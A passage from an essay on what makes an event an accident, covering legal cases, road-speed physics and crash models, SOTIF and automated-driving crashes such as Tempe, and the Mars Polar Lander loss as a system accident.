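Walsh and colleagues do not assign the Eastland to a group, but it seems to belong with the ignored consequences. While Congress was debating the law, a shipping manager warned that the extra weight would make some lake steamers capsize. The lawmakers were thinking of the Titanic, an ocean liner that sank slowly enough that more lifeboats could have saved more people. Merton's "imperious immediacy" describes their state of mind fairly well.

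The distinction between ignoring a danger and managing it is the weakest part of the scheme, because it depends on whether the designers handled the danger "appropriately", and people can disagree about that for years. The distinction between anticipated and unanticipated dangers is clearer, and designers can anticipate more of them. Walsh and colleagues recommend the *premortem*, in which a team imagines at the start of a project that it has already failed and tries to explain why. People think of more risks this way than when they are simply asked what might go wrong.

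### Whether a foreseen side effect can be an accident

It may seem odd to call a crash caused by a deep stall an accident if the designers knew about the deep stall and built the aircraft anyway. Courts have had to settle similar questions because compensation depended on the answer. From 1897, British law entitled many workers to payment for injury "by accident". In *Fenton v J Thorley and Co Ltd* (1903), a workman had ruptured himself trying to turn a wheel. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the rupture was an accident even though he had meant to turn the wheel.

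Lord Macnaghten described an accident there as "an unlooked-for mishap or an untoward event which is not expected or designed". Lord Lindley described it as "any unintended and unexpected occurrence which produces hurt or loss". He added that people also use the word for the hurt itself, and often for both cause and effect without distinguishing them. Taken literally, both descriptions exclude anything that somebody foresaw.

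In the House of Lords' *Chief Adjudication Officer v. Faulds* (2000), Lord Clyde pointed out that Macnaghten was describing accidents rather than defining them, and wrote that neither expectation nor foreseeability provides an "acid test" of an accident. Police officers and prison warders know that somebody may attack them at work, but an injury from such an attack is still an accident. The claimant, a fire officer with 27 years' service, had developed post-traumatic stress disorder after attending many fatal fires and crashes. By four to one, the Lords sent his case back for further inquiry because nobody had established which event, if any, had caused the illness. Distress was an expected part of a fire officer's work, and Lord Clyde held that an illness arising from a stressful job was not enough without an identifiable accident.

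The judges' position makes sense if we distinguish expecting a kind of event from expecting a particular one. A fire brigade can be almost certain that some of its officers will be hurt this year without expecting a ceiling to fall on a particular officer tonight.

Moral philosophers draw a related distinction between intending a result and foreseeing it. Thomas Aquinas used it in the thirteenth century to defend killing an attacker in self-defence, and it is now the core of the *doctrine of double effect*. In the usual modern example, one pilot bombs houses to kill civilians and frighten their government. Another bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill about as many civilians next door. A common test is to ask whether the plan would have failed if the harm had not occurred. The first pilot's plan would have failed, but the second pilot would still have destroyed the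 factory and would have been relieved that no civilians died. Even when the harm is only foreseen, defenders of the doctrine require that the good at stake be large enough to justify it.

By this test, the designers of a T-tailed airliner do not intend deep stalls, because they would welcome a T-tail that could not deep-stall. A foreseen side effect can therefore be undesigned in Macnaghten's sense, and each crash it leads to can be unexpected. That seems enough to call such a crash an accident, whatever blame the designers deserve.

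It becomes harder to call unwanted harm an accident as the harm approaches certainty. The managers of a plant that regularly discharges waste into a river may want only to get rid of the waste and would be pleased if the fish survived. The harm is unwanted, yet hardly anybody would call the dead fish an accident. Similarly, in English criminal law since *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find that a defendant intended somebody's death if the defendant knew that it was virtually certain to follow. Insurance law is somewhat more generous where nobody caused the harm deliberately or recklessly. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *The meaning of 'accidental'*, damage from a natural event such as the spread of tree roots can count as accidental even when it was inevitable.

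The courts have also excluded some harms that the framework would include, such as harm from a machine's ordinary running. Airline passengers who developed blood clots on long flights blamed the cramped seats, but in 2005 the House of Lords rejected their claim under the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on air travel. According to Thompsons' *Deep vein thrombosis and air travel group litigation*, an accident under that treaty has to be an unusual or unexpected event outside the passenger and beyond the normal operation of the aircraft. Under the framework, a seat's tendency to cause clots is an unwanted property, and a clot is a manifestation of it.

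Another exclusion is slow harm. In 1948 the Lords denied that a slate worker with silicosis, a lung disease caused by years of breathing in dust, had suffered an accident, because his illness was the result of a *process*. An earlier claimant, a girl who got blood poisoning from many small cuts at work, had succeeded because each cut was a separate event. Ozone depletion is much more like silicosis. The framework's definition covers it only if an "event" can last for decades, and most people would not use the word "accident" that broadly. The classification doesn't change the task of a chemist looking for a better refrigerant.

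### Whose wants count

"Unwanted" has so far meant unwanted by the people affected, but those people often want different things. The sleepers in the street would like the lorry's reversing alarm to be quieter, while a pedestrian behind the lorry would probably like it louder. Expectations also differ. In *Board of Management of Trim Joint District School v Kelly* (1914), two pupils at an Irish industrial school had killed a master in a planned attack. His mother claimed compensation for a death by accident, and the House of Lords upheld her claim by four votes to three.

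Lord Dunedin, dissenting, thought that accident was the opposite of design, and the boys had designed the attack. The majority asked instead what the victim had designed or expected. *Accidental Murder*, a newspaper report of the time on Papers Past, gives Lord Loreburn's comparison with a railway guard hurt when some ruffian puts a log on the line. The harm is designed, but not by the guard. Loreburn also observed that, in ordinary speech, a soldier shot in battle does not die by accident, but a local resident shot while trying to escape the same battlefield may.

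Walsh and colleagues measure consequences against what designers and policymakers intended. By this standard, if a landmine's makers meant it to maim anyone who stepped on it, a farmer who loses a leg to it in wartime has not suffered an unintended consequence. The standard is practical because investigators can often learn from documents what the makers intended. But it leaves out the farmer's point of view, and it lets a company reduce the number of unintended consequences by intending more of the harm its products cause.

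The framework avoids some of this trouble by using a different group for each condition. A property is unexpected if the designers didn't predict it, and unwanted if it goes against the wishes of the people affected. The framework also excludes the designed function, so the soldier's death is not an accident, because a rifle is designed to wound enemy soldiers. The landmine is a harder case because the answer depends on what its makers built it to do. If they built it to stop soldiers, the fact that a farmer can also set it off is a further property, and an unwanted one. If they built it to maim anybody, the farmer's injury is not an accident, and the objection should be to the function itself.

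If everyone affected counts, almost every property is unwanted by somebody. This is tolerable as long as calling a property unwanted only records an objection and doesn't decide what to do about it. The sleepers' objection to the reversing alarm is real, but a town may reasonably overrule it to protect people walking behind lorries. It would be worse to call the noise wanted because a majority wants it, since nobody would then have a reason to look for an alarm that pedestrians can hear and sleepers can't.

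Some of the people affected cannot object because they have not been born yet. In 1930 refrigerator buyers wanted a gas that would not poison them, and the makers wanted to sell them one. The critical review estimates that unchecked emissions of CFCs and similar gases could have destroyed up to two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065. Most of the people alive then would have been born after Frigidaire chose its refrigerant.

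## Automobiles: the danger that comes with speed and mass

Midgley's team could look for a nontoxic refrigerant because a refrigerant does not have to be toxic to cool food. Car makers have less freedom because people use cars to move themselves and their belongings quickly, and anything that moves quickly carries energy that must be transferred to something else when it stops.

### The energy of a moving car

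A body of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy

E = ½mv².

For a 1,500 kg car at 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second) and at 50 km/h (13.89 metres per second), this gives

½ × 1,500 × 8.33² ≈ 52,000 joules, or 52 kJ

½ × 1,500 × 13.89² ≈ 145,000 joules, or 145 kJ.

The faster car has two-thirds more speed but 2.8 times the energy. The slower car has as much energy as it would gain in a fall of 3.5 metres, and the faster car as much as in a fall of nearly 10 metres. Brakes normally turn this energy into heat over several seconds, but in a collision, bending metal and human bodies absorb much of it in roughly a tenth of a second.

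Speed also makes a collision more likely. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. A car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 13.3 metres. At 50 km/h, it travels 13.9 metres before the driver touches the brake. If a child steps out 13.5 metres ahead, the slower car stops just short, and the faster one hits the child at 50 km/h.

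Part of this energy is bundled with the function, meaning that every available design that performs the function also has that energy. A 75 kg traveller moving at 50 km/h has about 7 kJ of kinetic energy in any vehicle. The other 145 kJ is the kinetic energy of the car itself, and a lighter vehicle would have less. A bicycle has very little of this additional energy, but it cannot carry two children and shopping at 50 km/h or shelter them from rain.

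The harm from a car's extra mass often falls on people outside the car. If a 1,500 kg car and a 2,500 kg car collide head-on at 50 km/h each and lock together, conservation of momentum means the lighter car's speed changes by 62.5 km/h and the heavier one's by 37.5 km/h. Buyers of heavy cars therefore gain some protection while increasing the danger to people in lighter ones, and pedestrians are even worse off.

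### The power model of speed and deaths

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson proposed in 1981 that crashes rise as a power of the average speed of traffic. If mean speed on a road changes from V₀ to V₁, the number of fatal crashes changes from Y₀ to

Y₁ = Y₀ (V₁/V₀)⁴.

In Nilsson's model, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of mean speed, so a 5% rise in speed increases them by about 22% (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22). *Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma* (2010) reports that he used the third power for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone (an increase of about 16% for the same rise in speed) and the second power for all crashes with injuries (about 10%). Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so in this model injury crashes rise in proportion to energy and fatal crashes in proportion to energy squared.

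Nilsson reasoned from physics, and later researchers estimated the exponents from data. In 2009 the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik estimated them separately for different types of road. The French government's road safety observatory reports that he found an exponent for fatal crashes of 4.1 on rural roads and motorways but only 2.6 on urban roads (ONISR, 2019). The exponents for deaths were a little higher, since a fast crash is more likely to kill several people.

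Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, combined studies published after 2000. They considered only changes in speed limits or enforcement, because speed humps alter the road as well as the speed. Their estimates were higher than the earlier ones.

| Version of the model | What it predicts | Exponent | Effect of 5% more speed |
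|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's original | Fatal crashes | 4 | +22% |
| Elvik's 2009 revision, rural roads and motorways | Deaths | 4.6 | +25% |
| Elvik's 2009 revision, urban roads | Deaths | 3.0 | +16% |
| Elvik and colleagues' 2019 revision | Deaths | 5.5 | +31% |

The power model has an odd consequence. It depends only on the ratio of the speeds, so slowing traffic from 30 to 20 km/h should prevent the same proportion of deaths as slowing it from 90 to 60. Elvik and colleagues also tested an exponential model, which uses the difference instead:

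Y₁ = Y₀ e^(β(V₁ − V₀)),

where β is about 0.08 for deaths when speeds are in km/h. Under this model a 5% rise adds about 22% to deaths if traffic was moving at 50 km/h, and about 43% if it was moving at 90. Both models fitted the data very well.

The 2019 exponent for deaths rests on only 18 estimates. Taken together, some of those from fast roads implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. The researchers called this implausible, and the exponent of 5.5 comes from roads where traffic started at 95 km/h or less.

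They found no sign that modern cars have made speed less important. They suggest that better brakes and steering aids could even strengthen the relationship between speed and crashes. In a situation where an old car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, a new one might just avoid the crash at 50 but not at 55. The suggestion is reasonable, but few of the data bear on it directly.

### Keeping the journey and removing the harm

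Drivers can slow down somewhat without making their journeys much longer. In one case that Elvik and colleagues list, Norway lowered the limit from 80 to 70 km/h on 741 km of road, and mean speed fell from 75.3 to 71.2 km/h. Deaths fell by 29% and injury accidents by 18%, while a 20 km journey took about 55 seconds longer. Lower speeds nearly always went with fewer casualties, but results at individual sites vary. On one short stretch of American road, injury accidents rose after both the limit and the mean speed fell.

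Other measures leave the speed alone and change how the body stops. The average deceleration of a passenger who slows from speed v to rest over a distance d is

a = v²/2d.

In a 50 km/h collision with a wall, an unbelted passenger keeps moving until the dashboard stops him, perhaps within 5 centimetres. His deceleration is then nearly 200 times the acceleration due to gravity. A seat belt ties him to the car while its front end, the crumple zone, folds up. If this lets him stop over 60 centimetres, he loses the same energy, but his deceleration falls to about 16 times gravity, which a healthy adult can often survive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has long estimated that a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death in the front seat of a car by about 45%.

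Seat belts and crumple zones mask a car's disposition to cause harm, as padding masks the fragility of a glass. Electronic stability control makes the conditions for harm rarer. When a car starts to slide away from the direction the driver is steering, the system brakes individual wheels to bring the car back. In 2007, NHTSA estimated that stability control would prevent about a third of single-vehicle crashes among cars and more than half among sport utility vehicles.

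Many such changes, together with better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving, have greatly reduced the American road death rate per mile. In the early 1920s roughly 20 people died per 100 million vehicle miles, though mileage figures from that time are rough. By the mid-1960s the rate was about 5.5. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025, or about 0.7 per 100 million kilometres, the second-lowest rate since the agency's series began in 1975. Deaths kept falling in early 2026. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* estimates 7,770 for the first quarter, 4.3% fewer than a year earlier.

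The death rate per mile driven has fallen by about 95% in a century, while cars became faster. At the old rate, the driving that Americans did in 2025 would have killed more than 600,000 people. It killed an estimated 36,640, which is more than in any year of the 1920s because people now drive so much farther. The overall fall doesn't show how much each safety measure contributed, since so many changed at once.

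### Whether makers must design for collisions

Much of this protection became standard only after a dispute over the purpose of a car. The Seventh Circuit's *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966) is the best-known statement of the manufacturers' side. Roy Evans was crossing a junction in a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon when another car hit it from the left. The Chevrolet had an X-shaped frame without side rails, and its side collapsed onto him. His widow argued that General Motors could foresee such collisions and should have protected him.

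The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected her claim. The judges held that a car's intended purpose "does not include its participation in collisions with other objects", even if the maker can foresee them. They compared this to people driving into lakes, which General Motors also knew happened, though nobody thought it had to fit cars with pontoons. They said that requiring cars to be safe in collisions was a matter for legislators. Judge Kiley dissented, citing a predictable toll of more than 45,000 deaths a year. He thought makers owed buyers reasonable protection against accidents that careful driving could not avoid.

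Two years later another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, took a view much like his in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). The driver of a Chevrolet Corvair had survived a head-on collision that drove the steering column into his head. The column's solid shaft began a few inches ahead of the front tyres, so it took the force of the impact early and carried it straight back to him. The court held that collisions are "clearly foreseeable by the manufacturer and are statistically inevitable", citing estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time involved in an accident that injures or kills somebody. Makers therefore had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries, but were liable only for the harm that the bad design added.

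A product's specification covers what it must not do to people as well as what it is designed to do. The Seventh Circuit was right that nobody builds a family car to collide, but it wrongly inferred a maker's duties from the designed function alone. The Eighth Circuit in effect added a limit on a further property, how the steering column moves in a crash, to every car's implied specification. The judges themselves described this limit as part of the car's function, which they said was to provide transport as safe as reasonably possible. That seems less tidy, because it blurs the difference between a car that doesn't run and one that runs but injures someone.

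The pontoons still need an answer, since drowning in a car is foreseeable too. The Eighth Circuit agreed that nobody has to build a car that floats. It quoted a test that balances the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of preventing it. If a precaution costs B per car and lowers the probability of a loss L by Δp, a reasonable maker takes it when

B < Δp × L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that side rails cost $50 per car and save a life in one car out of every 10,000, which comes to $500,000 per life saved. If pontoons cost $2,000 per car and save a life in one car out of a million, each life saved costs $2 billion. Comparing the cost per life saved distinguishes the two cases, which foreseeability alone does not.

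Most American courts followed *Larsen*. The Seventh Circuit itself abandoned *Evans* in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), a case about a driver who died of burns after his lorry's fuel tank ruptured in a collision.

### "Crash" or "accident"

Many people who work on road safety would object to the word "accident" in those judgments. Ronald Davis and Barry Pless announced in 2001 that the *British Medical Journal* would no longer use it. They argued that people take an accident to be unpredictable and therefore unavoidable, but most injuries are predictable and preventable. Campaigners add that using the word seems to clear a driver of blame before anyone has investigated, whereas "crash" describes the event without implying a cause.

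Elvik and colleagues mention this argument but do not find it convincing, and they keep using "accident". There are good reasons for their choice. The Eighth Circuit used "accident" throughout *Larsen* while holding a manufacturer to a duty of care. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes Highway Accident Reports, such as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which name probable causes and recommend changes. The NTSB does not assign blame in these reports, but only because that is a job for the courts.

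"Crash" also covers a different set of events from "accident". It includes deliberate ramming, which is not an accident from the driver's point of view, and excludes the death of a child from heat in a parked car. Campaigners may well be right that the word "accident" makes newspaper readers more forgiving, but an engineer who has defined it as an unplanned loss does not excuse anyone by using it.

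### ISO 21448: hazards without faults

The international standard ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. It does not cover an emergency braking system that works exactly as built but mistakes an overhead sign for a stopped lorry and brakes hard on a motorway. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

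*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines this kind of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to *functional insufficiencies* of the intended function or its implementation. An insufficiency may lie in the requirements, if they leave something out, or in the technology, if a sensor cannot detect things well enough. It may do no harm for years until a particular circumstance, called a *triggering condition*, brings out the hazardous behaviour. In the braking example, the condition might be a sign just over the brow of a hill. The insufficiency is a disposition, and the hazardous behaviour is the event in which it appears.

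Under the standard, engineers sort each driving scenario by whether they know about it and whether the car behaves hazardously in it.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Low sun blinds a camera, as tests have shown | A person in a mascot costume crosses the road, and the software does not detect her |
| **Not hazardous** | The car follows a clear road in daylight | A new model of bus appears, and the software handles it correctly |

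According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the goal is to shrink the set of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. Engineers search for these scenarios and then redesign the car or restrict where it may drive. A count of scenarios does not measure risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the severity and probability of harm also matter, and that engineers have to rely on statistical testing for unknown scenarios.

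To show with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than the American average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, its makers need about 272 million test miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn), and 272 million miles is the distance at which this falls to 0.05 for the average rate. Any important change to the software arguably restarts the count.

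The standard's wording also has gaps. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", on which the whole classification depends. "Intended functionality" is defined as "specified functionality", which is a little awkward when the specification itself is at fault, because what the designers intended may then differ from what they wrote down.

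### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel. The car's automated system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, and braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in less than 30 metres.

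NTSB investigators reconstructed what the software did with those seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
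| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

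Once the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the danger and the safety driver time to act, but the system did not warn the driver when it began. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software detected the emergency, with no lag in the brakes, it would have hit her at about 18 miles per hour, with a fifth of the energy.

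In the terms of ISO 21448, which did not exist at the time, the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road between junctions. The lack of provision for such people is what *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) calls a specification insufficiency. The scenario was hazardous, but whether it was unknown is less clear. Everyone knows that people cross roads mid-block. NTSB investigators faulted Uber for failing to manage an "anticipated" risk from the system's limitations, which suggests that the company knew of at least the general danger.

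The case also contains two unwanted properties, only one of which was in the specification. The software failed to account for people crossing mid-block, a situation that no written requirement covered. The specification did require the car to delay hard braking, so testing the car against it might have confirmed the delay as correct.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than either property, and found that her phone had distracted her. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force, so the claim that nothing failed is true only of the machinery. But the investigators also described such inattention as a typical effect of watching automation that usually works,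 and the driver had already completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. They criticised Uber for doing too little about this effect.

Some of the danger could be removed. The Volvo came from the factory with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's braking active. It also changed its own software to retain an object's path after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when a collision was certain.

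### The record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest fleet. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

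The advantage varied by city. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but 35% lower in San Francisco. A single national percentage therefore depends heavily on where the cars drove.

Waymo calculates that over about 271 million miles, through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. That implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Chance matters with so few crashes, and a standard 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

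The human benchmark is more doubtful. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, while companies must report theirs to NHTSA under different rules. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that the driverless data are much harder to sort through. The average human driver also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a car that beats the average may not beat a sober, attentive driver by nearly as much. Deaths are too rare to settle the matter. Waymo's total is close to the 272 million miles calculated earlier, but that figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo.

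Comparisons of crash types need similar care. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes that automated and human drivers have, and notes that a type which falls by a larger percentage than the total also shrinks as a share of the total. It follows that a type which falls by a smaller percentage grows as a share. If all crashes fall from 100 to 20 and rear-end crashes fall from 20 to 10, the rear-end share rises from a fifth to a half even though the number of rear-end crashes has halved. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that the cars had become worse at avoiding rear-end crashes.

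Automation can also add dangers that human drivers seldom pose. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and carried out its standard response, which was to pull over. The woman was still underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet.

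## Accidents in which no part fails

In Tempe, the car's machinery worked as built, but the person supervising it was looking away. Engineers often cite the loss of Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed NASA spacecraft, as an accident in which every part did what its specification required. The lander disappeared on 3 December 1999 while descending towards the south polar region of Mars.

### How Mars Polar Lander was lost

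Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the Mars Polar Lander for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Just before entering the atmosphere, the spacecraft turned its antenna away from Earth, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had decided that it would not transmit during the descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) therefore bases its account of the cause on design documents and ground tests.

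The lander was meant to slow down first with a parachute and then with engines. At about 1,500 metres, still under the parachute, it would unfold three legs. A magnetic sensor in each leg signalled when the foot touched the ground. The flight software then had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds, or their thrust might tip the lander over. A signal from one leg was enough, because the lander might come down at an angle.

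Unfolding the legs also jolted the sensors. In most tests this produced a false signal, typically lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two touchdown readings in a row as a landing. JPL reconstructed the probable sequence:

1. The legs unfold, and one sensor gives a false signal long enough for two readings. The software sets a variable for that leg to "true", meaning that the leg has touched down.
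2. The false signal stops. Later readings show no touchdown, but nothing in the program sets the variable back to "false".
3. About a minute later, the radar measures a height of 40 metres. The software checks for stuck sensors by looking for two touchdown readings at that moment. It finds none and marks every sensor as good.
4. The software now allows an engine shutdown. Since the variable is true and the sensor is marked as good, it cuts the engines at once.

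The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity accelerates a falling body at about 3.7 metres per second squared, so after another 40 metres its speed would have been

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

or about 50 miles per hour, fast enough to destroy it.

A false signal registered only if it covered two readings, which were 10 milliseconds apart. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never could, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. For a length d in between, the chance is (d − 10)/10 if the signal is equally likely to start at any point between readings, so a 16-millisecond signal had a 60% chance. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a chamber at Martian temperatures. The three signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. In each test,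 one signal was long enough that it would certainly have ended the mission.

The board had little doubt about this explanation but called it only the probable cause. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board could not, without flight data, rule out several others, including an unsurvivable landing site and a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid.

### Why nobody caught the error

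The engineers who tested the legs knew about the false signals. The requirements for the whole lander also prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the craft was 12 metres above the surface, a height later changed to 40 metres. But whoever copied these requirements into the software's specification left that restriction out. The specification did require the software to start reading the sensors well before landing, to keep the processor's load steady, since sudden changes had caused trouble on other missions. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, attribute the early start to the programmers, but JPL's documents show that the lander's requirements called for it.

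The project had several chances to find the error. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were miswired because of a mistake in a wiring drawing. The technicians noticed when they pushed up on the feet and nothing registered. They corrected the wiring and pushed again, and the software registered a touchdown, but they never repeated the unfolding.

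Engineers also simulated a sensor stuck permanently on. The software correctly ignored it, which gave them confidence in the design, but nobody simulated a brief signal. A test engineer on the 2001 lander later did so by accident, pressing the touchdown button too early and letting go, and was surprised when the engines still cut out. The fix was one line of code that resets the variable before the software compares each pair of readings.

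Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* classes the loss as a *system accident*, Perrow's term for an accident that arises from interactions among parts. It contrasts this with a component failure accident, in which one or more parts break down. The software met its specification, which required two successive touchdown readings from a sensor marked as good. The false signals were normal behaviour for the sensors.

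Whether the software failed depends on which document defines its job. It failed by the lander's requirements, which ruled out what it did. Leveson's classification is still more useful for prevention, because a more reliable sensor or processor would not have saved the lander. The requirement was not passed from one group of engineers to another. Some of the lander's designers also expected the false signal while others did not, which complicates any definition that treats "the designers" as one person.

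### What a fault tree can miss

A *fault tree* is a diagram of the ways in which an unwanted event could come about. Engineers put the event at the top and work backwards to its possible causes, joining them with "and" and "or". Suppose the top event, T, is that the lander's engines stop too early. A simple tree might be

T = V ∨ E ∨ (S ∧ H),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". V stands for a fuel valve jamming shut, E for the computer losing power, S for a sensor sticking on, and H for the health check missing it. With invented and independent probabilities of 0.001 for V and E and 0.01 for S and H, the probability of T is about

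0.001 + 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0021.

Every cause in this tree is a component failure, so the calculated risk would be zero if every part were perfect. But a lander made of perfect parts would still have crashed. The tree omits the branch in which a false signal occurs during unfolding and the software stores it. Storing the signal has no failure rate, because every copy of the program does it every time. If the false signal is also nearly certain, the true probability of T is close to 1.

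Engineers can add such a branch, and in this case they did. After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, the lander's companion spacecraft, in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts, who drew a fault tree for the coming landing and included a premature touchdown signal in it. They had identified the right hazard, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns, and its account of the software turned out to be wrong.

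After the loss, another fault tree led engineers to a second error in the code. It could have stopped the lander from switching to its backup receiver if the main one had failed during the descent.

The complaint about starting from component failures therefore applies better to *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers list the parts and ask what happens when each one fails. Before launch, the project had done a version of this analysis for the whole lander but had not made a formal fault tree for it.

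### Two ways a verified system can misbehave

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a design has a required property, instead of only testing it. This is called *formal verification*. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, describes two ways a system can misbehave even after such a proof.

An accident can happen without any part failing because nobody thought of a requirement. Engineers may prove that a system has every property they listed, yet it does harm because it lacks one they left out. The missing property may be hard to think of because it describes the whole system rather than any one part. "Traffic jam", for example, means nothing when applied to a single car. Suppose engineers prove that their self-driving cars never collide and never exceed the speed limit. In heavy traffic the cars might still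 produce a phantom jam, a wave of braking with no obstacle at the front. The engineers would have found the problem if they had written down "traffic keeps moving" as a requirement and tried to prove it.

The other way is that nobody thought of an interaction. Rushby writes it like this:

A ‖ B ⊢ P

A ‖ C ⊢ Q

A ‖ B ‖ C ⊬ P

A, B and C are components, and P and Q are properties that the engineers want. The sign ‖ means "running together with", and ⊢ means that the combination on its left provably has the property on its right. Strictly, ⊬ means only that there is no such proof, but Rushby has in mind cases where the system actually violates the property. In words, A and B together guarantee P, and A and C together guarantee Q, but when all three run together, P no longer holds.

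Leveson and Thomas describe an incident that fits this pattern. A car rental company in Washington State equipped its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. On land, a car (A) with the device (B) started for the customer who parked it (P), and the state's car ferries (C) had been getting cars across the water (Q) for years. When the rental cars were on the ferries, they moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them during the crossing, and they blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

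The ferry is a new source of behaviour, and it made one of the proof's assumptions false. The device guaranteed P only if nothing but a thief ever moved a car with its engine off. The result may look odd to anyone who has studied logic, where adding a premise to a valid proof never destroys its conclusion, but here the addition made an existing premise false. For the lander, A is the touchdown software, B the sensors and C the unfolding legs, and the false assumption is that a sensor gives a signal only when a foot meets the ground.

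Rushby's remedies depend on how the trouble gets in:

- Engineers can remove functions that nobody needs, so that there is less to interact.
- They can partition a computer so that one program cannot overwrite another's memory or take all the processor's time.
- They can monitor the assumptions while the system runs, and treat a component as failed when it violates one.

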